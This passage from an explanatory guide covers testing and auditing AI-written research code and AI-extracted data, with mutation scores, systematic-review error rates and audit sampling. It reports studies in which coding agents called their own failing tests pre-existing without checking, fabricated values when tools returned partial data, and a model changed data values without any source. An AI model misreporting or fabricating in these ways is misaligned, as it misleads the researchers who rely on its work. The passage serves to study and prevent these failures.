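| 10 °C everywhere gives a mean of 10 | Returns 10: missed | Returns 10: missed | Returns 7.5: caught |
| Adding 5 °C everywhere raises the mean by 5 | Rises by 5: missed | Rises by 5: missed | Rises by 3.75: caught |
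| Swapping the two cells' temperatures lowers the mean | Stays at 15: caught | Falls from 630 to -600: missed | Falls from 15 to 7.5: missed |
| 30 °C at the equator and 0 °C at latitude 60 give 20 | Returns 15: caught | Returns 630: caught | Returns 15: caught |

The first two tests alone give a mutation score of one in three. The surviving mutants show that the suite lacks a test on a field that varies with latitude. Adding the last test in the table kills all three mutants.

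Line coverage, a more common measure, is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. It would not have revealed the gap, because the uniform field runs every line of the correct program. Low coverage is still a warning. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests ran only 27.0% of the lines that agents had changed in Python projects, and 61.5% in Java. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. All the tests can therefore pass without running any of the new code.

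Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them. For example, the cosine of a latitude equals the cosine of its negative, so replacing one with the other changes nothing. Doubling every weight also changes nothing, because the factor cancels. Someone has to identify these "equivalent mutants", or the score will make the tests look worse than they are.

Programs such as mutmut and cosmic-ray generate mutants automatically, for example by changing a "less than" sign to a "greater than" sign. Barnes also cites a 2026 analysis suggesting that language models produce mutants closer to real bugs than traditional tools do. The main drawback is computing time. A two-minute set of tests takes 100 hours to run on 3,000 mutants one after another. Barnes expects running the mutants to be the slowest part of thorough testing, partly because they can interfere with one another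 when they run in the same copy of the code. For a single analysis, breaking the three or four most important lines by hand takes a few minutes and gives much of the benefit.

Coding agents can write tests with high mutation scores, which measure how well tests detect deliberate changes to the code. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), tests by Claude had an average mutation score of 0.752, compared with 0.647 for Cursor, 0.546 for Codex and 0.566 for tests written by people. But mutation scores use the existing code as the standard, so tests can score well even if that code is wrong.

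### Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

Suppose the agent omitted the cosine weights and then writes tests by reading its own code. It calculates that 30 and 0 should give 15, and the program passes. This test will even detect many mutants of the unweighted program. If a colleague later adds the missing weights, the test will fail, making it look as if the colleague introduced an error.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often faulty code leads language models to write tests that require the wrong behaviour. They asked 11 models to write tests for 318 faulty pieces of code from 17 Java projects, then ran every test on both the faulty code and a corrected version. A useful test fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code, while a misguided test does the opposite.

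| What the model saw | Useful tests | Misguided tests |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty code | 2.98% | 3.84% |
| The faulty code and a description of its purpose | 3.17% | 3.80% |
| The description only | 4.50% | 2.69% |
| Neither | 2.52% | 1.62% |
| The corrected code | 8.51% | 0.46% |

Models that saw the faulty code wrote more tests that expected the bug's wrong output than tests that exposed the bug. Adding a description made little difference while the code was visible. When the models saw only the description, at least one test exposed the fault in an average of 73 of the 318 pieces of code, up from 45. The percentages in the table are low partly because a bug often shows up only for particular inputs, so most tests give the same result on the faulty and correct versions.

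In this experiment, a language model wrote the description after reading the faulty code, and the description sometimes repeated the bug. A specification that a researcher wrote before the code existed is better than such a description. The models date from 2025, but newer ones may not be safer, since the models that wrote the most useful tests from corrected code also tended to write the most misguided tests from faulty code.

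*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a separate study in which tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%. There is also some contrary evidence. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) took ten real bugs, wrote a plain-language requirement for each, and asked five models for the expected results. The models' answers agreed more with the requirements than with the program being tested. Ten bugs from one Java library are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits the idea that models do better when they work from a description of what the code should do.

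Current agents have the same weakness. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 programming tasks in which each stage extended the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests then checked the new behaviour. Agents ended 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing, and 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests. Across all stages, 50.4% passed the hidden tests, so code that passed an agent's own tests was only slightly more likely to pass them than code overall.

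In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent called the failure unrelated or said it had existed before, but in only 23 of those had it confirmed this by running the test on the earlier code. Even when an agent's tests covered every requirement, 45% of the stages failed the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues examined 60 of the failures that an earlier mistake could not explain. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly described the behaviour that the agent got wrong. The tasks were ordinary software features rather than scientific analyses, for which specifications are often less complete.

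An agent's tests can also avoid the part of the program that matters. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents tend to add more mocks, or stand-ins for real parts of a program. For example, a mock that always supplies a station height of 250 metres lets a test run without the internet, but the test doesn't check what happens when a real download fails.

Separating the tests from the code takes some planning:

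- The researcher works out a few expected results by hand from the specification, before the agent writes any code. For the temperature program, the two-cell example is enough to start with.
- A new session, preferably with a different model, writes further tests from the specification in a folder that does not contain the code.
- The agent that writes the code can run these tests but can't change them.
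- When a test fails, a person compares both the test and the code with the specification.
- Each bug that anyone finds later becomes a new test, as Bridgeford and colleagues advise, so that it can't return unnoticed.

A new session removes the influence of the faulty code, but the second model may make the same mistake as the first. If the specification says only "mean temperature", both may leave out the weights. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that writing expected results from a plain-language specification improved fault detection, but not enough to make it reliable, and concluded that people still have to check the tests. The results worked out by hand are therefore the most valuable part of the test set.

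The tests should also be ordinary scripts. Barnes advises against asking an AI agent whether a result looks right, because a script applies the same rule every time and other people can read it.

### When the test is wrong

Even careful people write faulty tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, uses hidden tests to decide whether a model has fixed a real bug. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in at least 59.4% of the cases.

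In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the problem description did not mention. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

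o3 kept failing these 138 problems, so they were the most likely to have bad tests, and the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole set. Still, at least about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. OpenAI sells coding models, which look better if the tests are to blame for their failures. But OpenAI also concludes in the same report that models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes their scores less impressive.

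OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were again too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. This second fault was the human reviewers' most common choice for 9.4% of the tasks, while an AI-assisted review found it in only 4.1%.

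Wrong tests are a particular problem when an agent is told to make every test pass. If a researcher forgets the weights and writes 15 instead of 20 as the expected mean, the agent may remove the weights from a correct program. It helps to keep the calculation of each expected result next to the test, in this case (1 × 30 + 0.5 × 0) ÷ 1.5 = 20, so that a reader can check it. Tests also shouldn't require anything the specification leaves open, such as particular function names.

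### What people notice in the output

Tests cover only the problems that somebody thought of. *When Errors Become Narratives*, the June 2026 study of a working agent system, describes in unusual detail the failures that tests missed. The system, a personal assistant, ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its owner summaries and alerts. It had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. Over eight weeks, the owner documented 22 failures during which the system appeared to be working normally. A person reading the output noticed about 70% of these failures, often because a summary looked thin or hadn't arrived.

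The failures had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, a program looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong. The tests passed because their author had made the same wrong assumption when setting up the test files. In another, 67 of the automatic checks had been running empty code for months and reporting success. The owner discovered this only when he deliberately broke something to confirm that a new check would fail, and it did not fail. This was in effect a mutation test, and the case is a good reason to see every new check fail once before relying on it.

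These results do not show that people are better than tests at finding errors. The study left out every fault that the tests caught before it could cause a silent failure, so the 70% does not reflect how many faults the tests stopped. It covers one system and one attentive owner, who classified the failures himself with help from Claude. The system also sent out readable messages every day, and errors in these are much easier to notice than errors in one column of a data file.

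The study gives a reasonable picture of how automatic checks and reading the output by hand fit together. The owner reviewed 15 of the failures and found that his automatic checks at the time would not have fully prevented any of them. After he added new checks, they would have blocked at least half of the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases. He also set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, without writing any code. A researcher could do the same with maps, plots and a few dozen random records, looking at the edges and extreme values first.

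### Searching the code for known mistakes

Some tools check code by reading it instead of running it. One is Samsonau's scicode-lint, which takes one to three minutes per file. Precision and recall measure how well such a tool works. Precision is the share of its warnings that point to real faults, and recall is the share of real faults it finds.

| What the tool searched | Precision | Recall | Who judged the warnings |
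|---|---|---|---|
| Notebooks, for preprocessing leakage | 65% | 100% | People |
| Notebooks, for multi-test leakage | 80% | 18% | People |
| Notebooks, for overlap leakage | No faults found | 0% | People |
| 50 short AI-written programs with 148 planted faults | 58% | 85% | Claude |
| Published research code used to improve the tool | 62% | Not measured | Claude |
| Other published research code | 54% | Not measured | Claude |

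Preprocessing leakage means using the test data when preparing the training data, for example to compute a mean for rescaling. Multi-test leakage means using the same test data repeatedly to choose between models, and overlap leakage means that some data appears in both the training and test sets.

A clean result from the tool is reassuring about preprocessing leakage but is little evidence against multi-test leakage or overlap, because the tool missed 82% of multi-test cases and every case of overlap, such as a patient with one row in the training set and another in the test set. Counting the identifiers that appear in both sets takes one line of code and would find that patient.

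Many of the warnings are false alarms. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of 20 warnings and 12 are real, each real fault takes about eight minutes to find, which is not long. Warnings in the critical category are less reliable, since few of them were correct in the first set of published code. Samsonau reports 97.7% accuracy on the tool's own test cases, but the results on other people's code are a better guide to what a new user will see.

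The tool reads one file at a time and may give different results on repeated runs. No outside users or institutions had validated it when Samsonau described it. Older programs that follow fixed rules are more precise for the few kinds of leakage they cover, and Samsonau cites one with 93% precision. None of these tools can assess whether a calculation suits the scientific question, so a search for known faults works best as a low-effort addition to tests on data.

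### Which test catches which error

| Error | Test most likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| Lost or duplicated records | Counts of rows and distinct identifiers before and after each step |
| Mixed units or leftover missing-value codes | Ranges for each station and month |
| Hidden default values | The most common values in each column, and a run in which a download fails on purpose |
| Missing or wrong weights | A known answer on data that varies with latitude |
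| Faulty handling of edges and gaps | A signal planted next to the edge or gap |
| A correction factor tuned to fit | Comparison with an established program on new inputs |
| Data leakage | Identifiers shared between training and test data, shuffled labels, and a search for known faults |
| The wrong quantity or method | Results worked out by hand from the specification |
| Tests that cannot fail | Mutation tests |

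## How AI misreads, mislabels or invents data

A program can pass every test and still give a wrong result if its input data is wrong. AI puts wrong values into datasets in four main ways. The table shows one example of each, from the input to the wrong entry.

| Failure | Input | What the AI does | Wrong entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread meaning | A temperature column containing the missing-value code 99.9 | Treats the code as a temperature | A mean of 19.2 °C instead of 15.0 °C |
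| Misread source | A government contract containing several dollar amounts | Picks the wrong amount | $34 million for a contract worth $35,000 |
| Wrong label | A comment containing the word "vulnerable" | Reacts to the word and ignores the context | A comment in a category where it doesn't belong |
| Invented value | A database query that returns only half the rows | Adds up the half it received | Total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 |

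Comparing entries with their source exposes only some of these failures. It would reveal the wrong contract amount but not the problem with 99.9, because that value appears in the station's file.

### Misread meaning

Suppose a file holds 100 daily temperature readings from one station. Ninety-five are real and average 15.0 °C. On the other five days the sensor failed, and the file contains 99.9. If a script treats these codes as temperatures, the mean is

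(95 × 15.0 + 5 × 99.9) ÷ 100 = 19.2 °C

That is an ordinary temperature, so nobody would suspect an error from the mean alone. If the code were -999, the mean would be -35.7 °C, and most readers would notice.

Converting units can hide the error further. In a Fahrenheit file that used the same code, 99.9 would become 37.7 °C, a possible summer temperature that could pass a range check. The mean would then be 16.1 °C.

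The error can also create a false trend. Each additional 1% of readings coded 99.9 raises the Celsius mean by about 0.85 °C. If an ageing sensor fails on 1% of days at the start of a decade and 2% at the end, the record will show about 0.85 °C of false warming.

Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, show how mishandling a missing-value code can change a research finding. They tested eight open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own computers without sending confidential data elsewhere. The models had to write scripts to turn raw answers from Next Steps, a long-running study of young people in England, into 102 variables ready for analysis. Nixon and colleagues then compared the results, cell by cell, with a dataset that experienced researchers had prepared.

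One of the weaker models, Ministral 3 14B, coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of -1. Its script ran without warnings, and the column looked normal. The difference in income at age 32 between people who had been in paid work at 19 and everyone else was -£38.64 in the correct data and +£10.60 in the model's data. The difference between White and Black African participants grew from £54 to £165, and went from statistically uncertain to apparently clear.

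The best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced 85.9% of the variables correctly, and its data gave the right answer in all six regressions that Nixon and colleagues checked. Missing values were its main weakness too. Of the variables it produced, 86.2% were correct, rising to 94.4% when the comparison left out missing values. The scoring was fairly lenient, because a categorical variable counted as correct if 95% of its cells matched.

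The models did well on variables with a common definition, such as sex and body mass index. None ever fully completed the task on housing tenure, whose categories are specific to the survey. They had detailed instructions and a description of every column, so documentation alone did not prevent these errors. With shorter instructions, at most 63.1% of the variables any model produced were correct.

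Column definitions cause errors that are harder to classify. In *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, Rosidi (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra a table of 40 orders and asked for the average delivery time. The model answered 2.6 days, counting from the day each parcel left the warehouse. The average was 6.09 days when counted from the day the customer placed the order. Rosidi holds that only the second answer is right, but a courier company might well want the first. This was a small demonstration on a trade website, and the question was ambiguous. The same ambiguity becomes a real problem when somebody publishes a "delivery time" column without defining it, because its users have to guess which of the two it contains.

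### Misread sources

In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that an AI tool had misread the value of contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, had written the first version by his second day in the job. His program used an OpenAI model to extract each contract's value and decide whether the department could do without the contract. The model put more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

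In a separate analysis of the program's instructions, ProPublica traced the errors to several causes. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. Some documents were outdated versions of a contract, which led to misleadingly large amounts. In other cases the model extracted an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were already available in public databases such as USASpending.

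A list of the most common values would have exposed the problem in seconds, because it would have shown about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. So many contracts are very unlikely to have the same value, and together they would total more than $37 billion.

Lavingia acknowledged the errors but said department staff later corrected them and no contract ended without human review. The department said its employees reviewed each decision several times. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the more than 2,000 contracts on the tool's list, but its reports do not show that a wrong value caused any cancellation. Lavingia had to use an older model. A current one would probably misread fewer numbers, but it would still give the wrong value if it received an outdated contract.

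Current models are good at copying numbers. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compared several models on tables from ten papers and found that they generally copied the same values. They differed mainly in which rows they included and how they wrote method names.

Choosing the right number is harder when a document contains many similar ones. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a language model's single attempt to extract results for 12 groups of patients in a cancer trial. Eight rows of the output contained at least one error, and two were missing. The paper uses this example to promote a more elaborate system that rereads the source, so it may be worse than a typical case.

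In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, most of the wrong information the model inserted came from elsewhere in the paper it was extracting data from. For example, the model reported the number of participants at the start of a study as the number at follow-up. A reviewer who searches the paper for such a number will find it, so they also have to read the sentence or table heading around it.

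Graphs are also difficult, because the model has to estimate values from an image. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) tested a system on nearly 12,000 data points about how materials respond to shock. The system was highly accurate overall but less accurate for values read from figures.

### Error rates in systematic reviews

Most measurements of how often AI extracts data wrongly come from systematic reviews, which combine the results of many earlier studies. People have to copy dozens of details from each study into a table. Researchers can run an AI system on papers that people have already processed and compare its entries with the human ones.

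Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, asked four models to extract 22 details from each of 91 articles. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to extract 48 details from each of eight studies of knee surgery. Three other studies break their results down in similar ways: *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, on health economics; *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*; and *Who Fails Where?* (2026), which extracted data from ultrasound reports instead of research papers. The human rates in the last row come from a methodological review cited in *Core open science practices in major medical journals*.

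| Study | Fields with fewer errors | Fields with more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sulaimanov and colleagues | Year, study design and other fixed choices: 7–11% | Sample size, type of validation and other details that need judgment: 85–97% |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | Author, year, journal and study design: 0% | Details of repeat surgery: 22% (GPT-5.2) and 25% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* | Patient characteristics: 9% wrong, but another 18% missing | Costs: 25% wrong |
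| *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* | Country, height and weight: 0% | Time since infection: 42% |
| *Who Fails Where?* | Dates: 3%; numbers: 7% | Categories and free text: higher than for dates and numbers |
| One person working alone, across many reviews | 15% at the low end, all fields together | Over 40% at the high end, all fields together |

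The studies define errors differently, so the rows are not directly comparable. Sulaimanov and colleagues counted an entry as right only if it matched the human entry exactly after minor clean-up. All four models scored zero on each article's main performance result because they wrote it in a different form. Excluding that field, they still matched only about 3% to 18% of the difficult fields. The journal's name is seldom hard to find, yet it matched in only about a third of cases, which suggests that differences in format caused many of the other mismatches. The models also ran without extended reasoning and received plain text instead of the original table layouts.

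Vivekanantha and colleagues accepted any answer with the same meaning, and the results were much better. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each got about 85% of the 384 fields completely right, and many of the remaining answers were incomplete rather than wrong. Both models were wrong in 15 fields, or 3.9%.

The paper's main claim is that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but its breakdown adds up to 339 (88.3%). The abstract repeats the higher figure, so even someone who extracts it accurately, by hand or with AI, will copy an apparent error.

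A person working alone may do no better than these models. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a review that found that having two people extract data independently reduces errors but does not eliminate them. The human entries used to judge the models also contain mistakes. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model was right and the human reviewer wrong in 3.25% of the fields in one review and 1.16% in another.

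The most useful studies compare complete methods of extracting data, including any human checking. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared human extraction with AI extraction checked by people in six ongoing reviews. Vivekanantha and colleagues describe a comparison of this kind in which the AI-assisted method was 91% accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. According to Sulaimanov and colleagues, AI-assisted extraction has matched or exceeded human accuracy. This is good evidence for using AI with human checking in systematic reviews, but it does not show how accurate the data would be without the checking.

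These rates also do not apply to old handwritten records, because Sulaimanov and colleagues used only articles that publishers had issued as digital text and excluded scans. A group that wants to transcribe weather logbooks with AI has to measure the error rate on its own pages.

People and AI also make different mistakes. In *Who Fails Where?*, the human extractor rarely misunderstood a report but often entered data in the wrong form, for example by failing to split a three-dimensional measurement across three fields. The model's errors were more often omissions or inconsistent terms.

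### Wrong labels

An AI system that assigns labels, such as the species in a photograph or the topic of a comment, can have a low error rate and still produce badly wrong totals. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 photographs of birds, 50 of which show a rare species, and mislabels 20 of them, an error rate of 2%. If all 20 are rare birds labeled as common, the model counts 30 rare birds instead of 50, which is 40% too few. If it instead mislabels 2% of each group, it misses one rare bird and counts 19 common birds as rare. The total is then 68, which is 36% too many.

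The overall error rate doesn't show whether a total is too high or too low. Researchers need the error rate for each class, which they can estimate from a sample with verified labels and use to correct the totals. Errors can also depend on conditions that change over time. If the model misses more rare birds in poor light, moving the cameras into the shade could make the species appear to decline.

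Models can misread text when a word has a special meaning in one field. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) tested several models on comments that people had already sorted into categories. The researchers made the task easy by choosing comments on which almost all the annotators agreed, but the models still failed on most categories. A GPT model put every comment containing "vulnerable" in the same category, and general technical words such as "debug" misled a Qwen model. Some models also returned tables with the wrong number of rows.

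These errors would be more common in some groups of comments than in others. If programmers use the word "vulnerable" more often than other participants, a model that reacts to the word will exaggerate the difference between programmers and the others.

Vague categories make mislabelling worse. Lavingia instructed the model to keep contracts that directly supported patient care, but didn't explain how the hospitals worked. The model recorded "not found" for every detail of one contract and still labelled it for cancellation. According to ProPublica, the contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients.

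People also struggle with unclear definitions. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, adjudicators audited human labels for data sharing and corrected about a third of them, mostly because reviewers had understood the category differently. Clear definitions and worked examples should therefore help both people and models.

AI can mislabel physical specimens too. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. It identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction, in which a ground-up sample scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on its crystal structure. Software interpreted the patterns.

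In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues challenged the claim. They argued that the automated analysis was unreliable and that many of the products were probably known compounds. In these known compounds, different kinds of atoms occupy the same positions at random, whereas the A-Lab had predicted new compounds with atoms in a regular order. The A-Lab's leaders accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the overall result.

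An ordered compound and a disordered one can produce very similar patterns, so a program that reports only the best match may hide uncertainty. *Dara* (2025) describes a later program that gives a specialist several possible interpretations of each pattern to examine, but someone still has to decide between them.

### Invented values

If a paper does not report the patients' average age, a language model extracting its data may enter a typical age instead of the correct entry, "not reported". In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found that seven values, or 4% of the data extracted by ChatGPT and Elicit (a research tool built on language models), were invented.

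In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model answered "not specified" for information that was in the paper more often than it invented data. Someone can fill the gap this error leaves, but an invented age is harder to notice because it looks the same as a real one.

AI can also invent values when attempting to repair data. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), Claude 3.5 correctly identified implausibly high fish consumption figures for some landlocked countries, including Afghanistan and Nepal, but then multiplied them by an arbitrary factor. The new figures had no source, though they may have looked more reasonable. Newer models may handle this better, but researchers can avoid the risk by having the agent flag suspicious values without changing them.

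### What agents do when a tool fails

A coding agent gets much of its data through tools, such as programs that read a file, query a database or fetch a web page. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested what happens when these tools fail. They gave four agents 30 tasks with known answers and made a tool fail in one of nine ways. Some failures returned an error, such as a refusal to open a file, and others returned incomplete or corrupted data. Each task had another route to the right answer.

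Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known one. It graded an answer as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, and as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. The table covers 2,100 runs.

| Agent's model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
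| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar numbers of correct answers, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. A model's success rate therefore doesn't reliably predict how often it fabricates. None of the four models tested was among the strongest available in 2026, and stronger models may fabricate less often.

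The rate of fabrication depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3% did, and 78.1% ended in an honest failure. In one task, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

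Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives it, then builds an answer on it. An incomplete table is harder to notice than a refusal because it looks just like a complete one.

To test this explanation, they made the same tool call fail at the same point and varied only what it returned. Incomplete data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, an empty result in about 20%, and a refusal in 16.0%. This is good evidence that what the tool returns affects how often models fabricate, though not equally for every model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with incomplete data and in none with a refusal, while the rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 37% and 33%.

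Agents that retried a failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried it three or more times. This difference may come from the faults themselves rather than from any benefit of retrying, since incomplete data produces no visible failure to retry and all runs with that fault therefore fall in the first group.

"Fabricated" is also a broad term here. It includes a total that an agent calculated from only half a table, although the agent did not invent the number and a person might easily make the same mistake. The wrong total still goes into the record with no sign that half the data was left out.

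Kaynar and colleagues tried several remedies. An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but did not reduce it when the data was incomplete, because the agent had no indication that anything was missing. A second, stronger model that supervised the agent, together with automatic checks, cut the overall rate to 10.8%, but the rate with incomplete data fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Some of the checks looked for the answer's numbers in the tools' output, or recalculated them from the rows the agent had received, so a correct sum of only half the rows would pass both.

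Reasoning before acting gave some protection. When the researchers removed that step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and to 52% with incomplete data.

A row count would address the cause more directly, though Kaynar and colleagues did not test one. Such a count would have revealed England's missing COVID-19 cases. The expected count must come from a source other than the data the agent received, such as the database's own count or a separate message from the institution that supplied the file.

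## Auditing AI-produced data before it is entered

Comparing every AI-supplied value with its source would take about as long as producing the dataset by hand. In an audit, software therefore checks every record for faults a program can recognise, and people check a random sample closely enough to estimate how many errors remain.

Take a team that has used a model to transcribe 50,000 temperature readings from scanned station logbooks. Its audit has six steps:

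1. Store the source location of every value, such as the page and line.
2. Run automatic checks on all the records and resolve whatever they flag.
3. Draw a random sample of records.
4. Have two people read the sampled entries from the scans without seeing the model's values.
5. Compare the two sets of values and calculate the error rate, with its uncertainty.
6. Accept the batch, repair part of it or reject it, under a rule written down before step 3.

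The automatic checks come before the sample because the sample describes the data only as they stood when the team drew it.

### Tracing each value to its source

For a temperature reading, the source location is the image file and the row on the page. For a number from a research paper, it is the page, the table or sentence, and the exact words around the number. The model can record these details as it works. Without this record, finding the source of a doubtful value months later may take longer than extracting it did.

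A program can then confirm that the quoted words occur on the stated page, which exposes many invented values. A person still has to read the surrounding words to check that the model chose the right number from the page. If the model can't give a location for a value, the cell should stay empty until somebody finds one.

The team also has to check the dataset starting from the source, because a sample drawn from the finished table can't include a reading that the model skipped. Someone should pick perhaps 100 logbook pages at random and confirm that every reading on them is in the table.

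### Recomputing what can be recomputed

Range checks and row counts work on data as they do on the output of code. A stronger check is possible when a record contains numbers that depend on each other. For example, many weather observers added up their readings at the end of the month. If the observer wrote a total of 642.0 and the transcribed readings add up to 648.0, a 21.4 may have been transcribed as 27.4. Software can check every month that has a total, and a person only needs to read the months where the totals disagree.

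Mathias Christmann, a chemist at the Freie Universität Berlin, recalculated the masses reported in nearly two years of a chemistry journal. Chemists who make a new compound usually report its mass to four decimal places as evidence for its formula. They measure the mass of a charged form of the molecule, often with an added hydrogen or sodium atom, and compare it with the mass they calculate from the formula. *What I Learned from Analyzing Accurate Mass Data* (Christmann, 2024) describes a Python script that extracts the formula and both masses from a PDF and repeats the calculation. The script highlights deviations above 10 parts per million. For example, a charged molecule with the formula C13H17NO3Na should have a mass of 258.1101, but a chemist who adds sodium as 23.0000 instead of 22.9898 gets a result about 40 parts per million too high.

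Christmann ran the script on 3,028 files of supporting information from *Organic Letters*, of which 2,912 contained mass data. It found no errors in 1,181 of these (about 40%), not counting the very common mistake of forgetting that a positively charged molecule has lost an electron, which changes the mass by only a few parts per million. An earlier preprint, *What I Learned from Analyzing Accurate Mass Data of 3000 SI Files* (2024), reported that one third of the files were consistent and followed the reporting rules.

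The 40% refers to whole files. Of the 101,883 individual measurements, about 9% had an error other than the missing electron. Most of these errors were minor, such as leaving the added hydrogen or sodium out of the formula. Another 280 were serious, because the chemists had used the wrong kind of mass. In some cases the measured mass agreed with the wrong calculation, which a genuine measurement should rarely do. Freie Universität Berlin's *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications* (2025) quotes Christmann as asking whether some measurements "may have been fabricated". The script checks only whether the numbers agree with one another, so it can't establish whether a measurement was fabricated or whether a formula belongs to the compound in the flask.

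Christmann had no experience with Python. He followed a four-hour tutorial and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to generate code, so the script itself needed auditing. He tested it on an artificial PDF containing examples of the main kinds of error. He published the script, which uses the existing library Molmass, along with the test file. He reports accuracy above 99% but does not explain how he measured it, and the paper does not report a hand check of a random sample of results.

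That omission means the 40% may be well below the true share of clean files. A file contains about 35 measurements on average. If the script wrongly flagged just 1% of correct measurements, it would fail about 30% of error-free files of that size (1 − 0.99^35 ≈ 0.30). Checking 300 flagged and 300 unflagged measurements by hand would have shown whether this happened. The serious errors are easier to believe because each one follows a recognisable pattern that a reader can confirm with a calculator.

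### Drawing and reading the gold sample

A random-number generator should choose the records from the whole batch. The first 300 records may all come from one station with a careful observer. Taking every reading from ten random pages is also a poor choice, because readings on the same page share the same handwriting and stains. Errors cluster in published data too. In Christmann's study, 9% of the measurements were faulty, yet 40% of the files had no faulty measurements. If the errors had been scattered at random, only a few percent of the files would have been free of them. A sample of 300 readings from 300 pages therefore gives more information than 300 readings from ten pages.

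The two readers see the scan with the right row marked, but not the model's value or each other's answers, which could influence them. If they disagree, a third person checks the scan. "Illegible" has to be an allowed answer, or the readers will guess.

Two readers are necessary because people make mistakes too. A single reader who misreads 1% of entries would create about three false discrepancies in a sample of 300, which is as many as the real errors expected from a model with a 1% error rate. If two readers each misread 1% independently, both would be wrong on only about one entry in 10,000. A smudged digit can mislead both in the same way, so the true figure is higher. At a minute per entry, two readings of 300 entries take ten hours.

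### Estimating the error rate

If a share p of all the records is wrong, the chance that n random records are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This shortcut works well for error-free samples of about 30 records or more. The sample sizes in the table come from the exact equation.

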